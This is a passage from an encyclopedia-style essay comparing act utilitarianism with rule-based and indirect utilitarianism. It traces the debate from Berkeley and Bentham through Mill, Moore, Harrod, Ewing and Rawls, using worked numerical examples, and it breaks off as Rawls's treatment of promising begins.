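# Act utilitarianism versus rule-based and indirect approaches

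## What act utilitarianism and its rivals say

Act utilitarianism is the view that an action is right if and only if no available alternative would produce more total well-being. It is the most direct form of utilitarianism, a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on how well lives go. Jeremy Bentham gave the utilitarian principle its best-known early statement in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed it over the following century. Philosophers still disagree about whether to apply the principle to single actions or to something more general, such as the rules that a society teaches. This disagreement is older than the labels "act" and "rule" utilitarianism, which Richard Brandt introduced in 1959. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* notes that Bentham and Mill sometimes applied the principle to actions and sometimes to rules.

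Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, opens with a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a dying patient who is in pain and has asked for it. For an act utilitarian, she acted rightly if and only if nothing else she could have done would have led to more well-being. Breaking the law doesn't matter in itself, but her prosecution and any alarm among her other patients do, because they affect people's well-being.

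### Utility, outcomes and alternatives

In most utilitarian writing, "utility", or "total well-being", means benefit minus harm, summed over everyone. Brad Hooker, a prominent defender of the rule-based view, uses "utility" this way (Hooker, in *Acts or rules?*). A benefit of a given size counts equally whoever receives it and whenever they receive it, and most utilitarians include animals. They disagree about what well-being consists of: pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge. Hooker thinks this seldom matters in practice where only human lives are at stake, since the same events usually serve a person's happiness, desires and flourishing together. Act consequentialism has the same structure as act utilitarianism but can also count goods other than well-being. G. E. Moore held a version that gave beauty and knowledge a value of their own.

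Act utilitarians aim for the greatest total well-being, which the old slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" misstates. Suppose one policy would give three people 2 units of well-being each, and another would give a single person 10. Under the slogan, the first policy seems better because it benefits more people, but act utilitarians favour the second because it produces 10 units in total rather than 6.

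An outcome is the whole world that would result from an action, including all its later history. In Eggleston's schematic example, an agent can perform any of seven acts, A1 to A7, which would result in the worlds W(A1) to W(A7). Act utilitarians rank those worlds by their total well-being. If one world has the most, the matching act is obligatory and the other six are wrong. If several tie for the most, any of the matching acts is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the outcome includes the action itself, so the pain of a beating counts along with whatever the beating leads to.

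An available alternative is anything the agent would do if she chose to. This definition comes from the Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, who argued for act utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism* (1973), a book he wrote with Bernard Williams, who argued against it. Smart's example is a dead man with dependants. Bringing him back to life would be better than giving his family money, but nobody can do that by trying, so the options include giving money and doing nothing but not reviving him. Limiting the duty to the best option open at the time also answers the complaint that nobody can ever discharge a duty to maximise because there will always be more good left to do.

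### Actual and expected consequences

Act utilitarianism comes in two forms because nobody can foresee the whole outcome of an action. In the actual-consequence form, an action is right if and only if no available alternative would in fact produce more well-being. In the expected-value form, an action is right if and only if no available alternative has a higher expected value. An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

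EV = (p₁ × v₁) + (p₂ × v₂) + … + (pₙ × vₙ)

Hooker gives the example of Jill explaining expected utility to Jack. She has a 60% chance of enlightening him, worth +5, and a 40% chance of befuddling him, worth −3, so the expected value is 3 − 1.2, or 1.8. Hooker says such precision is "utterly unrealistic" outside the classroom, where estimates are rough and partly guesswork.

The action with the highest expected value need not be the one most likely to turn out best. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that Richard Y. Chappell co-wrote, compares a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 50% chance of saving 150. The first has an expected value of 100 lives and the second 75, so the expected-value form of utilitarianism favours the first, even though the second is five times as likely to save anyone.

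The two forms can give different verdicts when an action's outcome depends on luck. The same chapter describes a patient with a chronic runny nose, whose doctor gives her a treatment that has a 1% chance of curing her and will otherwise kill her. It cures her. The doctor acted rightly on the actual-consequence form, but recklessly and wrongly on the expected-value form. In Smart's example of bad luck, a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 saves a stranger from drowning in a river, and the stranger is Hitler. Smart called an action "right" if it produces the best results and "rational" if it is likely to on the agent's evidence, so the rescuer acted rationally but did the wrong thing. Chappell and his co-authors treat the choice between the two forms as largely verbal, since a theory can use both ideas. Either way, the dispute over rules arises on both forms.

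### Rule utilitarianism and indirect utilitarianism

Rule utilitarianism is the view that an action is right if and only if it accords with the rules whose general adoption would produce the most well-being. If the view counts other goods besides well-being, it becomes rule consequentialism, which has been the more common name since the 1990s. Indirect utilitarianism is any view that evaluates rules, motives or ways of deciding by their utility, and uses them to guide or judge actions.

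The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article illustrates the difference with road signs. A yield sign lets drivers judge whether they need to stop, much as act utilitarians judge each case on its merits. A stop sign requires everyone to stop, even on an empty road. A rule utilitarian accepts the small loss from each needless stop because tired and distracted drivers misjudge junctions and cause terrible crashes. Motive utilitarianism replaces rules with motives, so an action is right if it would come from the motives that would be best for people in general to have.

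Eggleston warns that philosophers use the word "indirect" for two quite different positions. Some apply it to rule and motive utilitarianism, which reject the act utilitarian account of what makes an action right. Others apply it to act utilitarians who keep that account but advise people not to use it when deciding what to do. Hooker (*Rule Consequentialism*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) calls the second position partial rule-consequentialism, in which people decide by following rules but the rightness of their acts depends on the consequences.

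### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

That position depends on the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, which recurs throughout the dispute. A criterion of rightness is what makes an action right or wrong, whether or not anyone can apply the test. A decision procedure is the method a person should use to choose what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry uses golf as an analogy. The laws of physics determine where the ball goes, but a golfer who tried to calculate the forces before each swing would play badly.

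People who first meet act utilitarianism often take it for a decision procedure, and assume that its adherents must add up consequences before every choice. Hardly any utilitarian has ever recommended this. Bentham himself did not expect his method of calculating pleasures and pains to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment". Hooker gives five reasons why constant calculation would do badly by the utilitarian's own standard:

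- People often lack the facts about what their actions would cause.
- Finding out can cost more than the better choice would gain.
- People make mistakes in the sums.
- If everyone knew that everyone else was calculating, they would fear that others might talk themselves into theft or lies, and trust would suffer. These are expectation effects, the good or harm that comes from people knowing how others are disposed to act.
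- To calculate impartially all the time, people would have to lose their special concern for friends and family, and much happiness would go with it.

Act utilitarians recommend familiar rules: keep promises, don't steal, look after your own children. Smart treated these as rules of thumb, which a person follows because they usually pick out the best action and drops when they plainly do not. In his example, a man jumps into a river to save someone from drowning without stopping to wonder whether the person is a dangerous criminal, because he knows that saving people is almost always right. Other act utilitarians want people to be more deeply committed to the rules. On the version Eggleston describes, a person should value honesty and loyalty for their own sake, and should feel guilty at the thought of betraying them even when she is convinced that betrayal would do more good.

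An act utilitarian who has good habits may behave exactly as a rule utilitarian does. They still disagree about the occasional case where following a good rule leads to a worse result than breaking it. The rule utilitarian holds that the person who kept the rule acted rightly, while the act utilitarian holds that she acted wrongly but was right to have the habit that led her to do so. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can comfortably accept both parts of the act utilitarian's view.

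### What act utilitarians count

Act utilitarianism counts all of an act's effects, though critics also sometimes misread it as counting only the immediate gains and losses to the people present. If someone loses her friends' trust by breaking a promise, that loss goes into the total. So does a bad precedent, if other people follow it because she set it, and a change in her character, if breaking this promise makes the next one easier to break. Smart considers such effects throughout. He counts the loss of confidence that follows a broken promise, treats strengthening or breaking a habit as something a person can do deliberately, and suggests that Hitler's rescuer might deserve a medal, since rewarding the desire to save life encourages others to have it.

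Act utilitarianism also counts harms that come about through someone else's free choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on consequentialism describes a man who gives a friend a set of steak knives. Their pattern reminds her of something horrible her husband did, and she stabs her husband to death with one. Most people, and the law, would say that she caused his death and the gift did not. Traditional consequentialists still count his death as a consequence of the gift, because it would not have happened otherwise.

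Act utilitarianism judges an act by its consequences, which do not include what would happen if everybody did the same. If everyone cut across a lawn, the grass would die, but one walker's crossing does not make everyone else cross, so the death of the lawn is not a consequence of it. If ten people follow because they saw her cross, and would not have crossed otherwise, then all eleven crossings count. Smart objects that the argument from universal conduct treats "everybody does it" and "nobody does it" as the only possibilities, when in most cases some people do and some don't.

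Act utilitarians also treat existing rules as facts about the world. Eggleston observes that cremating a revered elder has different effects in a society that forbids cremation than in one that accepts it. The act utilitarian takes account of the outrage that breaking the prohibition would cause, but gives the prohibition no further authority.

### A promise in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anna has made a promise to Ben and that keeping it would produce 100 units of well-being. Breaking it would let her do something for Carla that produces 110 units, but if people found out, the lost trust would reduce well-being by 50 units. Breaking the promise therefore has an expected value of 110 − (50 × the chance of discovery).

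| Chance of discovery | Keeping | Breaking | Act utilitarian verdict | Verdict under a rule of promise-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 110 − 15 = 95 | Keep | Keep |
| 10% | 100 | 110 − 5 = 105 | Break | Keep |

The act utilitarian verdict reverses at a 20% chance of discovery, where the two options are equal. The rule utilitarian verdict does not change, provided that the best rule about promises has no exception for gains this small, though hardly anyone thinks the rule would have no exceptions at all.

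The table uses expected value. On the actual-consequence form, Anna has to wait for the outcome to learn whether she acted rightly. Breaking the promise is right if nobody finds out (a result of 110), even if the risk of discovery was 30%, and wrong if word gets out (a result of 60), even if the risk was 10%.

Wider effects can change the verdict. Suppose that breaking this promise would also make Anna a little more careless with later ones, for an expected loss of 6. The expected value of breaking it then falls from 105 to 99 in the low-risk case, and an act utilitarian favours keeping it. The calculation still excludes the collapse of promising that would follow if everybody broke their word, because Anna's act would not cause it.

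The same figures show why an act utilitarian might want Anna to have a fixed habit of keeping promises. Suppose she faces many such choices, half with a 30% risk and half with a 10% risk, and leave aside any harm from carelessness. If she always keeps her promises, she averages 100. If she judges every risk correctly, she keeps the high-risk promises and breaks the rest, averaging 102.5. But if self-interest makes every risk look like 10% to her, she breaks them all and averages 100 again. Perfect judgement gains only an average of 2.5 per promise, so modest losses from time and worry, or a few errors, would make the habit the better procedure. The act utilitarian would still have to say that the habit led her to do wrong in the low-risk cases.

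### The objections

Most of the argument over act utilitarianism concerns three objections. One is that the consequences of an act are unknown. The 30% and 50 in Anna's case were made up, and a real promise has effects that last for centuries. Eggleston gives the example of Hitler's ancestors, who could not have known that by having children they were helping to cause the Holocaust.

Another objection is that act utilitarianism neglects rules. In 1930 W. D. Ross, a British critic of utilitarianism, imagined a case in which keeping a promise would do 1,000 units of good and breaking it would do 1,001 units for somebody else. He thought it absurd that one extra unit should settle the matter. Pointing to the effects of broken promises on trust does not answer him, since he could stipulate that the totals already include them. Rule utilitarians instead conclude from such cases that the test of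 utility should apply to the practice of promising rather than to each promise.

The remaining objection is that act utilitarianism neglects character. Honesty, loyalty and love seem to require people to care about something other than total well-being. For example, someone who stays loyal only while loyalty produces the most well-being is a poor friend.

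## From Berkeley to Moore, 1712–1912: rules within early utilitarianism

### Berkeley and Paley

The idea that people should follow rules chosen for their utility is almost 250 years older than the name "rule utilitarianism". In *Passive Obedience* (1712), which began as sermons at Trinity College, Dublin, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley used it to argue that subjects must never rebel against their government. His opponents thought that subjects could lawfully resist a government whenever the public good plainly required it. Berkeley agreed that morality exists for the public good, but denied that this permitted resistance.

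Berkeley reasoned that God is good and needs nothing for himself, so he must want the good of his creatures. Before anyone has kept or broken a moral law, God has no reason to prefer one person to another, so he must want the well-being of everyone, in all nations and ages. People could pursue that end by each doing whatever seemed best for the public on each occasion, or by all keeping fixed rules that would promote well-being if everyone observed them. Berkeley objected to judging case by case because working out the effects of every action is impossible, and would take too long even if it were possible. He added that no one could judge another person's conduct, even the killing of a father, because each person's only standard would be a private opinion about what was best at the time.

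Berkeley therefore held that the public good should guide people when they frame moral rules, but that in ordinary life their conduct "must be always shaped immediately by the rule". He thought we may infer that a rule is a law of nature if it would promote well-being when everyone kept it, but may not infer that a single action is lawful because it would do much good and no harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls him arguably the first rule-consequentialist.

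Berkeley held that moral prohibitions are absolute, even if keeping one ruins a person's family and country. If a prince whose kingdom depended on him fell over a cliff, God would not suspend gravity to save him, and Berkeley thought people should keep moral rules just as consistently. Anyone who made exceptions whenever the public good seemed to require them would be keeping the rules in name only. Duties to act, such as the duty to help others, left more room for discretion because they can conflict, whereas a person can always refrain from everything the rules forbid. The obedience Berkeley demanded was "passive" in that a subject who could not in conscience carry out a law could refuse, provided he accepted the penalty without resisting.

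Berkeley knew the objection that a rule is only a means to an end, so there is no point in following it when doing so defeats that end. He replied that a rule is binding because God decreed it, not merely because it is useful, and that people discover God's decrees by working out which rules are useful. A rule utilitarian who leaves God out of the theory needs another answer to the objection.

William Paley, in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), also treated utility as the sign of God's will. Cambridge made the book part of its curriculum, and Le Mahieu (2002), in *Paley's Moral Philosophy*, credits it with a central part in spreading utilitarianism in England. Paley imagined a rich landowner who corrupts and oppresses his neighbours, and whose heir is wise and generous. Killing the landowner looks useful, but Paley thought it wrong. Since he held that "whatever is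 expedient is right", he had to deny that the killing was useful. He distinguished an action's particular bad consequences, the harm it directly causes, from its general bad consequence, the violation of a useful rule. The assassin violates the rule that only public authority may put a man to death for his crimes, and Paley thought that this outweighed any local benefit.

He counted the violation so heavily because he thought nobody can permit one action and forbid another without showing a difference between them. Excusing this assassin would mean excusing everyone who kills a person he thinks harmful. Similarly, a forged coin costs whoever receives it a guinea or less, but general permission to forge coins would end the use of money.

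One forged coin does not destroy money, however. Paley asked whether it is fair to blame a single action for the harm of a thousand. He answered that the reason for prohibiting an action is proportionate to the harm that would come from tolerating all actions of that sort. This is a good reason to have a law against forgery, but it doesn't show that any particular forgery does so much harm. On secret crimes, he argued that anyone who excuses one is proposing a general rule that secrecy justifies anything, but this again concerns what would happen if everyone had permission. He added that God will reveal all secrets at the Last Judgement, a reply that works only for people who believe in one.

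### Bentham on alarm and danger

Jeremy Bentham explained the wider harm of a crime without appealing to God. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he traced the effects of a single highway robbery. The primary mischief falls on particular people: the victim, who loses his money and fears for his safety; the creditor he was about to pay; and the son who expected some of the money. The secondary mischief spreads to people nobody could list in advance. Travellers who hear of the robbery feel alarm, which is itself a pain, and face danger, because one robbery makes others more likely.

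Bentham explained how one robbery can make others more likely. It can give someone else the idea and make robbery look easy. Until the authorities punish the robber, punishment looks less certain to others. And where robbery is common, robbers feel less shame. Alarm and danger can occur separately, since a false report of robbery can frighten a neighbourhood, and robbers may be planning an attack on people who suspect nothing.

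An act utilitarian can count all these effects, but they give less reason to keep a rule when nobody will find out. An act that stays secret causes no alarm and carries little danger of setting a bad example.

Bentham's argument is weaker when he turns to a man who doesn't pay a tax. He thought non-payment causes no alarm because nobody can picture a victim. He also admitted that the harm from a single unpaid share is "far from certain", since the government might provide the same services without one small sum. He still classed non-payment as mischievous, partly because the harm would be certain if all payments stopped at once. This reasoning is close to Paley's and has the same difficulty, since one man's non-payment doesn't make everyone else stop paying.

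### Austin's general rules

John Austin, a legal philosopher in Bentham's circle, stated the early rule view most plainly. He wrote in *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), "Our rules would be fashioned on utility; our conduct, on our rules". He thought one should judge an act's tendency by asking what would probably happen if people generally did acts of that class. He used the tax example too. One man's evasion may even have good effects, since the money is useful to him and the treasury won't miss so small an amount. Evasion is still wrong, in Austin's view, because the government couldn't survive general evasion.

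Austin allowed exceptions in rare and momentous cases, and his main example was resistance to a bad government. He thought someone considering rebellion should set aside the rule of obedience and weigh the probable consequences directly, though wise and good people might still disagree about the answer. Berkeley had also held that utility should select the rules, but he insisted that the rule of obedience was absolute.

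### Mill and the sailor's almanac

John Stuart Mill, who had studied law with Austin, answered an objection that critics still raise, that people have no time before acting to work out what will promote the general happiness. He replied in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people have had the whole of human history to work it out. Experience has taught them how murder and theft affect happiness, so nobody needs to work it out again when tempted to kill or steal. For Mill, rules such as "do not steal" are secondary principles, which apply the first principle of utility to ordinary life. He compared them to the nautical almanac, a book of tables that gives the positions of the sun, moon and stars in advance. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors take the tables to sea because they "cannot wait to calculate" them.

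The comparison answers the complaint about time, but it leaves open whether a person should follow a secondary principle that plainly gives the wrong answer. J. O. Urmson, an Oxford philosopher, argued in 1953 that Mill thought so. On his interpretation Mill held four things:

- An action is right if it accords with a moral rule and wrong if it breaks one.
- A moral rule is correct if recognising it promotes the ultimate end, happiness.
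- Moral rules are justified only where the general welfare is at stake to more than a negligible degree.
- Where no rule applies, actions are neither right nor wrong, though they can be better or worse in other ways.

Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, disputed Urmson's use of Mill's almanac comparison as evidence. A real almanac always agrees with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. To make the two cases match, Smart imagined irregular heavens in which the almanac is right only 99% of the time, while a long direct calculation is always right. Sailors in a hurry would sensibly use the almanac, but a sailor who had done the calculation and was sure of it would be foolish to steer by the almanac instead. On this view, the comparison supports only rules of thumb. Smart agreed that other passages in Mill favour Urmson, and suspected that Mill had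 never thought much about the distinction.

One of those passages is the formula that actions are right "in proportion as they tend to promote happiness". Urmson thought that only kinds of action can have tendencies. Drinking tends to cheer people up, but a single glass either cheers a person up or doesn't. Earlier utilitarians did not restrict the word this way. In *Of Human Actions in General*, a chapter of his 1789 book, Bentham made the "general tendency" of an act depend on "the sum total of its consequences", the good ones less the bad. In the later chapter on mischief, he included probable as well as certain consequences. If Mill inherited this usage, the formula fits act utilitarianism well.

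Urmson's best evidence is in chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill wrote that we call an action wrong only if we think the person ought to be punished for it, by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. Act utilitarianism instead counts any action that falls short of the best as wrong. Suppose a woman gives a tenth of her income to a hospital when giving a little more would have done slightly more good overall. An act utilitarian has to say that she acted wrongly, but on the account in chapter 5 she did so only if she ought to be reproached, at least by her own conscience. Yet the chapter ends with a case that favors the act-utilitarian reading, in which Mill says that it may be a duty to steal food or medicine, or to kidnap a doctor, to save a life.

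Roger Crisp argued in a 1997 guide to *Utilitarianism* that Mill was an act utilitarian about what makes actions right and gave rules a role in deciding what to do. The clearest support for this is Mill's 1872 letter to the logician John Venn (*Collected Works*, vol. XVII). Mill agreed with Venn that an action should be tested by its own consequences, not by what would follow if everyone did the same. He added that asking what would happen if everyone did the same is, for the most part, the only way to discover the tendency of the particular act.

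In the letter, Mill treats the universal test as evidence about single acts, almost the reverse of how Austin had used it. The letter is strong evidence against Urmson's first claim, although Mill wrote it privately, eleven years after the book. It doesn't explain chapter 5. In the 1970s the American philosopher David Lyons proposed that, for Mill, an action is wrong if guilt and blame for it would be justified. This reading fits chapter 5 better than Urmson's or Crisp's, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula about promoting happiness, because whether an action does harm doesn't settle whether blaming someone for it does good.

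### Sidgwick on the utility of praise

Henry Sidgwick made this separation explicit in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). Praise and blame are themselves actions with consequences, so a utilitarian deciding whether to praise someone should ask what good the praise will do, which the usefulness of the conduct does not determine. In Smart's summary, it can be expedient to praise an inexpedient action and inexpedient to praise an expedient one.

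An example in the book by Smart and Williams shows that an act utilitarian can have reason to honour someone who acted wrongly. An act utilitarian fighting on the just side in a war captures the commander of an enemy submarine. The commander's courage and skill have done great harm, so everything he did was wrong in Smart's sense of the word. His captor should still honour him, because that encourages courage and skill in the captor's own crew.

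Sidgwick's distinction explains several judgements that seem to favour the rule view. People hesitate to condemn someone who kept a good rule with a bad result, but readily condemn someone who broke one and happened to do good. An act utilitarian can endorse both reactions, since rewarding rule-keepers and discouraging rule-breakers usually does good, while holding that the first person acted wrongly and the second rightly. The drawback is that blame no longer shows whether an action was wrong. Sidgwick accepted similar consequences, including that utilitarians might do more good by not spreading their doctrine too widely.

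### Moore's case for never breaking a useful rule

G. E. Moore reached conclusions almost as strict as Berkeley's from a theory that judges each act by its results. In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct," the fifth chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he defined a person's duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative. On this definition, a moral law such as "do no murder" is a claim about the effects of murder, and evidence could in principle refute it.

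Moore next argued that to be sure an action is her duty, a person would need to know all its effects "throughout an infinite future", the value of each effect, and the same for every alternative. Nobody knows all this, so nobody can be sure of her duty. In ethics, he concluded, we can only try to find which of the few alternatives likely to occur to people is best.

Even that task requires assuming that an action's later effects won't reverse the balance, since people can foresee effects for only a few years, or at most a few centuries. Moore suggested that this might be true because an action's effects spread out over time into trifling changes across a wide area, until "it will be all the same a hundred years hence". He acknowledged that nobody had proved this, and that without a proof we have no rational ground for thinking any action even probably right. Philosophers returned to this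 gap about a century later.

If we grant the assumption, we can learn only what is generally better in the near future. Moore compared an ethical law to an engineer's prediction that a bridge will carry a certain load. The prediction may be very probable, but an accident or a construction fault can always falsify it. A few common rules meet this standard. Murder wastes effort by making people insecure. Property, industry, temperance and promise-keeping help people get the things they need before they can have anything else of value. Because any society needs these rules to survive, they can be defended without settling what is good in itself. Rules of chastity are less secure, since the usual defence relies on feelings such as jealousy, which a civilised society might lack.

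Moore accepted that breaking a useful rule must sometimes be best, since no rule is best in every case. But he concluded that someone who thinks she has found such a case should still keep the rule. Keeping it is better in most cases, her knowledge of effects and values is poor, and she probably wants something she would gain by breaking it. Moore thought that her judgement could therefore never outweigh the general probability that breaking the rule is wrong. He also argued that even a justified exception sets a bad example, because other people will copy what it has in common with ordinary wrongdoing, and that the person herself will find the next exception easier to approve.

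Moore advised people to follow a rule only if it is both generally useful and generally practised. In his view, the good a rule would do if everyone kept it gives a person no reason to keep it when others don't. He doubted, for example, that one person does any good by abstaining from kinds of theft that are normal in their society. Berkeley and Austin, by contrast, used the results of general observance to help decide which rules bind. Moore thought that most choices fall under no established rule, and that in those cases people should judge the likely results directly and usually prefer near and probable goods that they care about to distant ones.

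Moore treated keeping the rule as a decision procedure, not a criterion of rightness. In *Ethics* (1912) he accepted the paradox that a person can deserve severe blame for choosing an action that turns out to be right.

In his half of the book he wrote with Williams, Smart briefly criticized Moore for exaggerating both the usefulness of rules and people's tendency to unconscious bias. He didn't accuse Moore of worshipping rules, because Moore had a rational motive for keeping them, which was his doubt that anyone could identify the exceptions. Smart also agreed that an accepted rule might sometimes be a better guide than a person's own calculation. His example was a man who has informally promised to take one job and is then offered a better-paid one, and who may well underrate the harm of breaking his word and overrate the good he could do with the money. But Smart denied that the rule is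 the better guide in every case.

The invented figures in the table illustrate what the disagreement depends on. They give the chance that a person is right when she decides she has found an exception, assuming her judgement is equally reliable in ordinary and exceptional cases.

| Keeping the rule is best in | Her judgement is correct in | Chance that a supposed exception is real |
|---|---|---|
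| 99% of cases | 90% of cases | 8% |
| 99% of cases | 99.9% of cases | 91% |
| 80% of cases | 90% of cases | 69% |

Moore's reasoning works well in the top row. Out of 1,000 cases, the agent spots 9 of the 10 real exceptions but also mistakes 99 ordinary cases for exceptions, so most of the cases she identifies as exceptions are not. With a more reliable judge or a less reliable rule, the result reverses. Moore's "never" therefore holds only if every useful rule is very reliable and everyone's judgement is fairly poor. He supported this with general observations about human nature but no measurements, and Smart offered no measurements against it.

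Smart also said that Moore's argument from probability was faulty in detail. One fault is that it compares how often each policy succeeds but ignores how much is at stake. In the top row, suppose that wrongly breaking a promise loses 1 unit of well-being, while rightly breaking it gains 50 because it allows someone to fetch a doctor in time. Breaking the promise is then better than keeping it by an expected (0.083 × 50) − (0.917 × 1), or about 3.2 units, even though the person is probably mistaken about the exception. Moore himself said that people should weigh the size of a good against the chance of getting it when no established rule covers their choice. If they may do the same where a rule does apply, a large enough emergency can justify breaking the rule.

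## The rule alternative and the charge of rule worship, 1936–1959

### Harrod's million lies

Moore thought that nobody should ever break a useful rule, but only because people cannot trust their own judgement about exceptions. In *Utilitarianism revised* (1936), the Oxford economist Roy Harrod offered a reason to follow useful rules that would apply even to someone with perfect judgement. Most British moral philosophers had by then lost interest in utilitarianism. Critics such as Ross had pointed out that people feel bound to tell the truth even when a lie would do more good. Harrod thought a utilitarian could explain why they are right to feel this.

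Kis, in *Kant hatása az utilitarizmus fejlődésére*, a Hungarian study of Kant's influence on utilitarianism, recounts Harrod's main example. Suppose a million people each tell a lie that does more good than harm, even after allowing for the damage that each lie does to public confidence. The million lies together may still destroy far more confidence than a million times what one lie destroys. People can live with the occasional lie, but they can hardly rely on anyone who tells the truth only when it is useful. With invented figures:

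| | Good done | Confidence lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lie among truthful people | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| A million lies, if the losses simply added up | 5 million | 1 million | +4 million |
| A million lies, as Harrod saw it | 5 million | 20 million | −15 million |

Harrod therefore tested an action by asking what would happen if everyone in similar circumstances did the same. Paley and Austin had asked a similar question about forged coins and unpaid taxes, but Harrod explained when asking it changes the answer. Judging lies one by one would give the same verdict as judging them all together if the harm grew in proportion to the number of lies, as in the second row, but the verdicts differ when the harm grows faster than that.

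Harrod called this a Kantian principle, after Immanuel Kant's demand that people act only on principles they could will as universal law. Kis thinks Kant would have disowned it, because for Harrod the reason not to lie is still the happiness that general lying would destroy. Harrod's test also permits anyone to tell a certain sort of lie if the suffering it prevents would outweigh the lost confidence even if everyone told lies of that sort.

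An act utilitarian can accept Harrod's arithmetic. If a million lies do 20 million units of harm, many of them must do much more than 1 unit each, and a person who knew that confidence was close to collapse would have good reason not to lie. The disagreement is about the lie in the top row, told where most people are truthful and will remain so.

### Why hypothetical results should matter

The Cambridge philosopher A. C. Ewing took up this disagreement in 1953 in *What Would Happen If Everybody Acted Like Me?*, where he asked how anyone could object to an action by citing the results of something that certainly will not happen. He admitted that the objection looks odd, but thought that people rely on it and are often right to. His clearest case is a man in Britain early in the First World War, when military service was voluntary. The man reasons that enlisting would do harm on balance, because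 it will not shorten the war, he may die or lose a limb, and his family will worry. Ewing thought almost everyone would reject this reasoning and reply that if everybody behaved that way, the country would lose the war.

Ewing tried to turn the reply into a proof that a utilitarian would have to accept. If staying at home is right for this man, it is right for everyone whose circumstances are similar in all the ways that matter. It cannot be right for all of them, because it would be disastrous if they all stayed at home. So it isn't right for him. But a utilitarian also judges the man's choice by its own effects, and on that test he should stay at home, so the same choice comes out both right and wrong.

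One way to escape the contradiction is to count other people's conduct among the circumstances, so that the man may stay at home because enough others are enlisting. Ewing rejected this because it goes against moral conviction. He added that even if far too few men were enlisting, one more recruit would make no appreciable difference, so the man would still have no utilitarian reason to go. He concluded that people really object to the unfairness of leaving others to bear a burden that the man should share. A utilitarian could allow for this only by giving fairness a value of its own, which Bentham would not have done.

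Ewing also saw that the test condemns too much if people use it without limits. It would be a disaster if nobody farmed, but this doesn't oblige anyone to become a farmer. He thought that the test could support a duty to do something only where:

- the actions produce a good result when many people do them;
- the result keeps improving as more people join in;
- one person's share does too little good to outweigh the hardship of contributing;
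- contributing does involve some hardship;
- the result is out of reach unless people contribute who have no greater obligation than this person and would suffer no less.

It is also hard to decide what counts as doing the same. Kant held that a person may not lie even to a would-be murderer who is looking for his victim. Ewing agreed that general lying would destroy trust, but he saw no harm in a general practice of lying to murderers, and he thought this smaller class was the relevant one. His harder example is a supporter of the British Liberal Party deciding how to vote. The best general practice may depend on whether the supporter considers all voters, all Liberals or the Liberals in his own constituency. Ewing advised taking the largest class whose members share every seriously relevant feature. Much of the argument in the 1960s about whether the rule view collapses into the act view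 concerned which features are relevant.

### Hanging an innocent man

Lies, taxes and votes are fairly mild test cases, because an act utilitarian who gets them wrong is at worst unreliable or unfair. In 1947 the Oxford philosopher E. F. Carritt described a much worse one. He argued that if some very cruel crime became common and the police could not catch any of the criminals, a utilitarian might have to approve of hanging an innocent man as an example, provided everyone could be brought to think him guilty. The hanging would deter as effectively as a real punishment. It would fall short of the utilitarian ideal only because the victim was less likely than a real criminal to commit such a crime in future.

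The Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey gave the objection its best-known form in 1957. In his example, a sheriff in the southern United States knows that a Black man is innocent of a rape the town believes he committed. Framing the man will prevent riots against Black residents that would probably kill people, but the riots will go ahead if the sheriff looks for the real culprit instead. An act utilitarian can point to effects that the sheriff may have overlooked. The truth may come out, the real rapist is still free, and an official who has framed one man will find it easier to frame another. But critics can answer, as Ross did about promises, by stipulating that the totals already include these effects.

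### Rawls on practices

John Rawls, an American philosopher who later became one of utilitarianism's best-known critics, was still defending it in the 1950s. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), he answered Carritt by distinguishing between justifying a practice and justifying a particular action within it. He used "practice" to mean an activity defined by a system of rules, such as a game, a trial or a parliament.

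Rawls imagined a son asking his father why J was put in jail. The father answers that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. If the son had asked why people put other people in jail at all, the father would have said that it protects good people from bad ones. The first answer justifies J's punishment by what he did, as a judge must, and fits the retributive view that wrongdoers deserve punishment. The second justifies the practice of punishment by its future benefit to society, as a legislator should, and fits utilitarianism. Rawls thought that the two theories seem to conflict only because philosophers apply both to the same question.

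Carritt had written that "we" would be justified in hanging the innocent man. Rawls asked who "we" are and what authority they have to decide such things. If an official is to have this power, the rules of an institution must grant it, and the utilitarian should evaluate that institution. Rawls imagined one, which he called "telishment". Its officials may stage a trial and condemn an innocent man whenever they think this would best serve society, but only during a wave of offences like the one they charge him with. Rawls pictured the officials as senior judges who consult the chief of police, the minister of justice and a committee of the legislature.

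Telishment would go badly even by utilitarian standards. Nobody could check the officials or easily tell whether they had stayed within their powers. Citizens would not know whether a convicted man was a criminal or a victim of telishment, whether to pity him, or whether they might be next. Rawls compared ordinary punishment to a system of prices, which discourages crime because people know the penalties in advance. Telishment would be like a shop whose prices change at random and whose customers learn the price only after agreeing to buy.

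This is a forecast about how people would react, and Rawls claimed only that his approach makes utilitarianism much less likely to justify too much. A critic can look for a society in which telishment would increase overall utility. McCloskey (1965), in *A non-utilitarian approach to punishment*, held that rule utilitarianism copes with unjust punishments no better than act utilitarianism does. He agreed that usefulness matters in choosing punishments, but thought that people must settle which punishments are just before they can tell which are morally permissible. Rawls did make one strong point, that Carritt's plan works only if the public believes that courts convict the guilty, and a public rule allowing officials to convict the innocent would undermine that belief.

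### Why a promiser may not reopen the question

Rawls's other test case was promising. Utilitarians were supposed to explain the strictness of promises by saying that each breach damages a valuable practice. Ross had raised three objections to this, and Rawls took them seriously:

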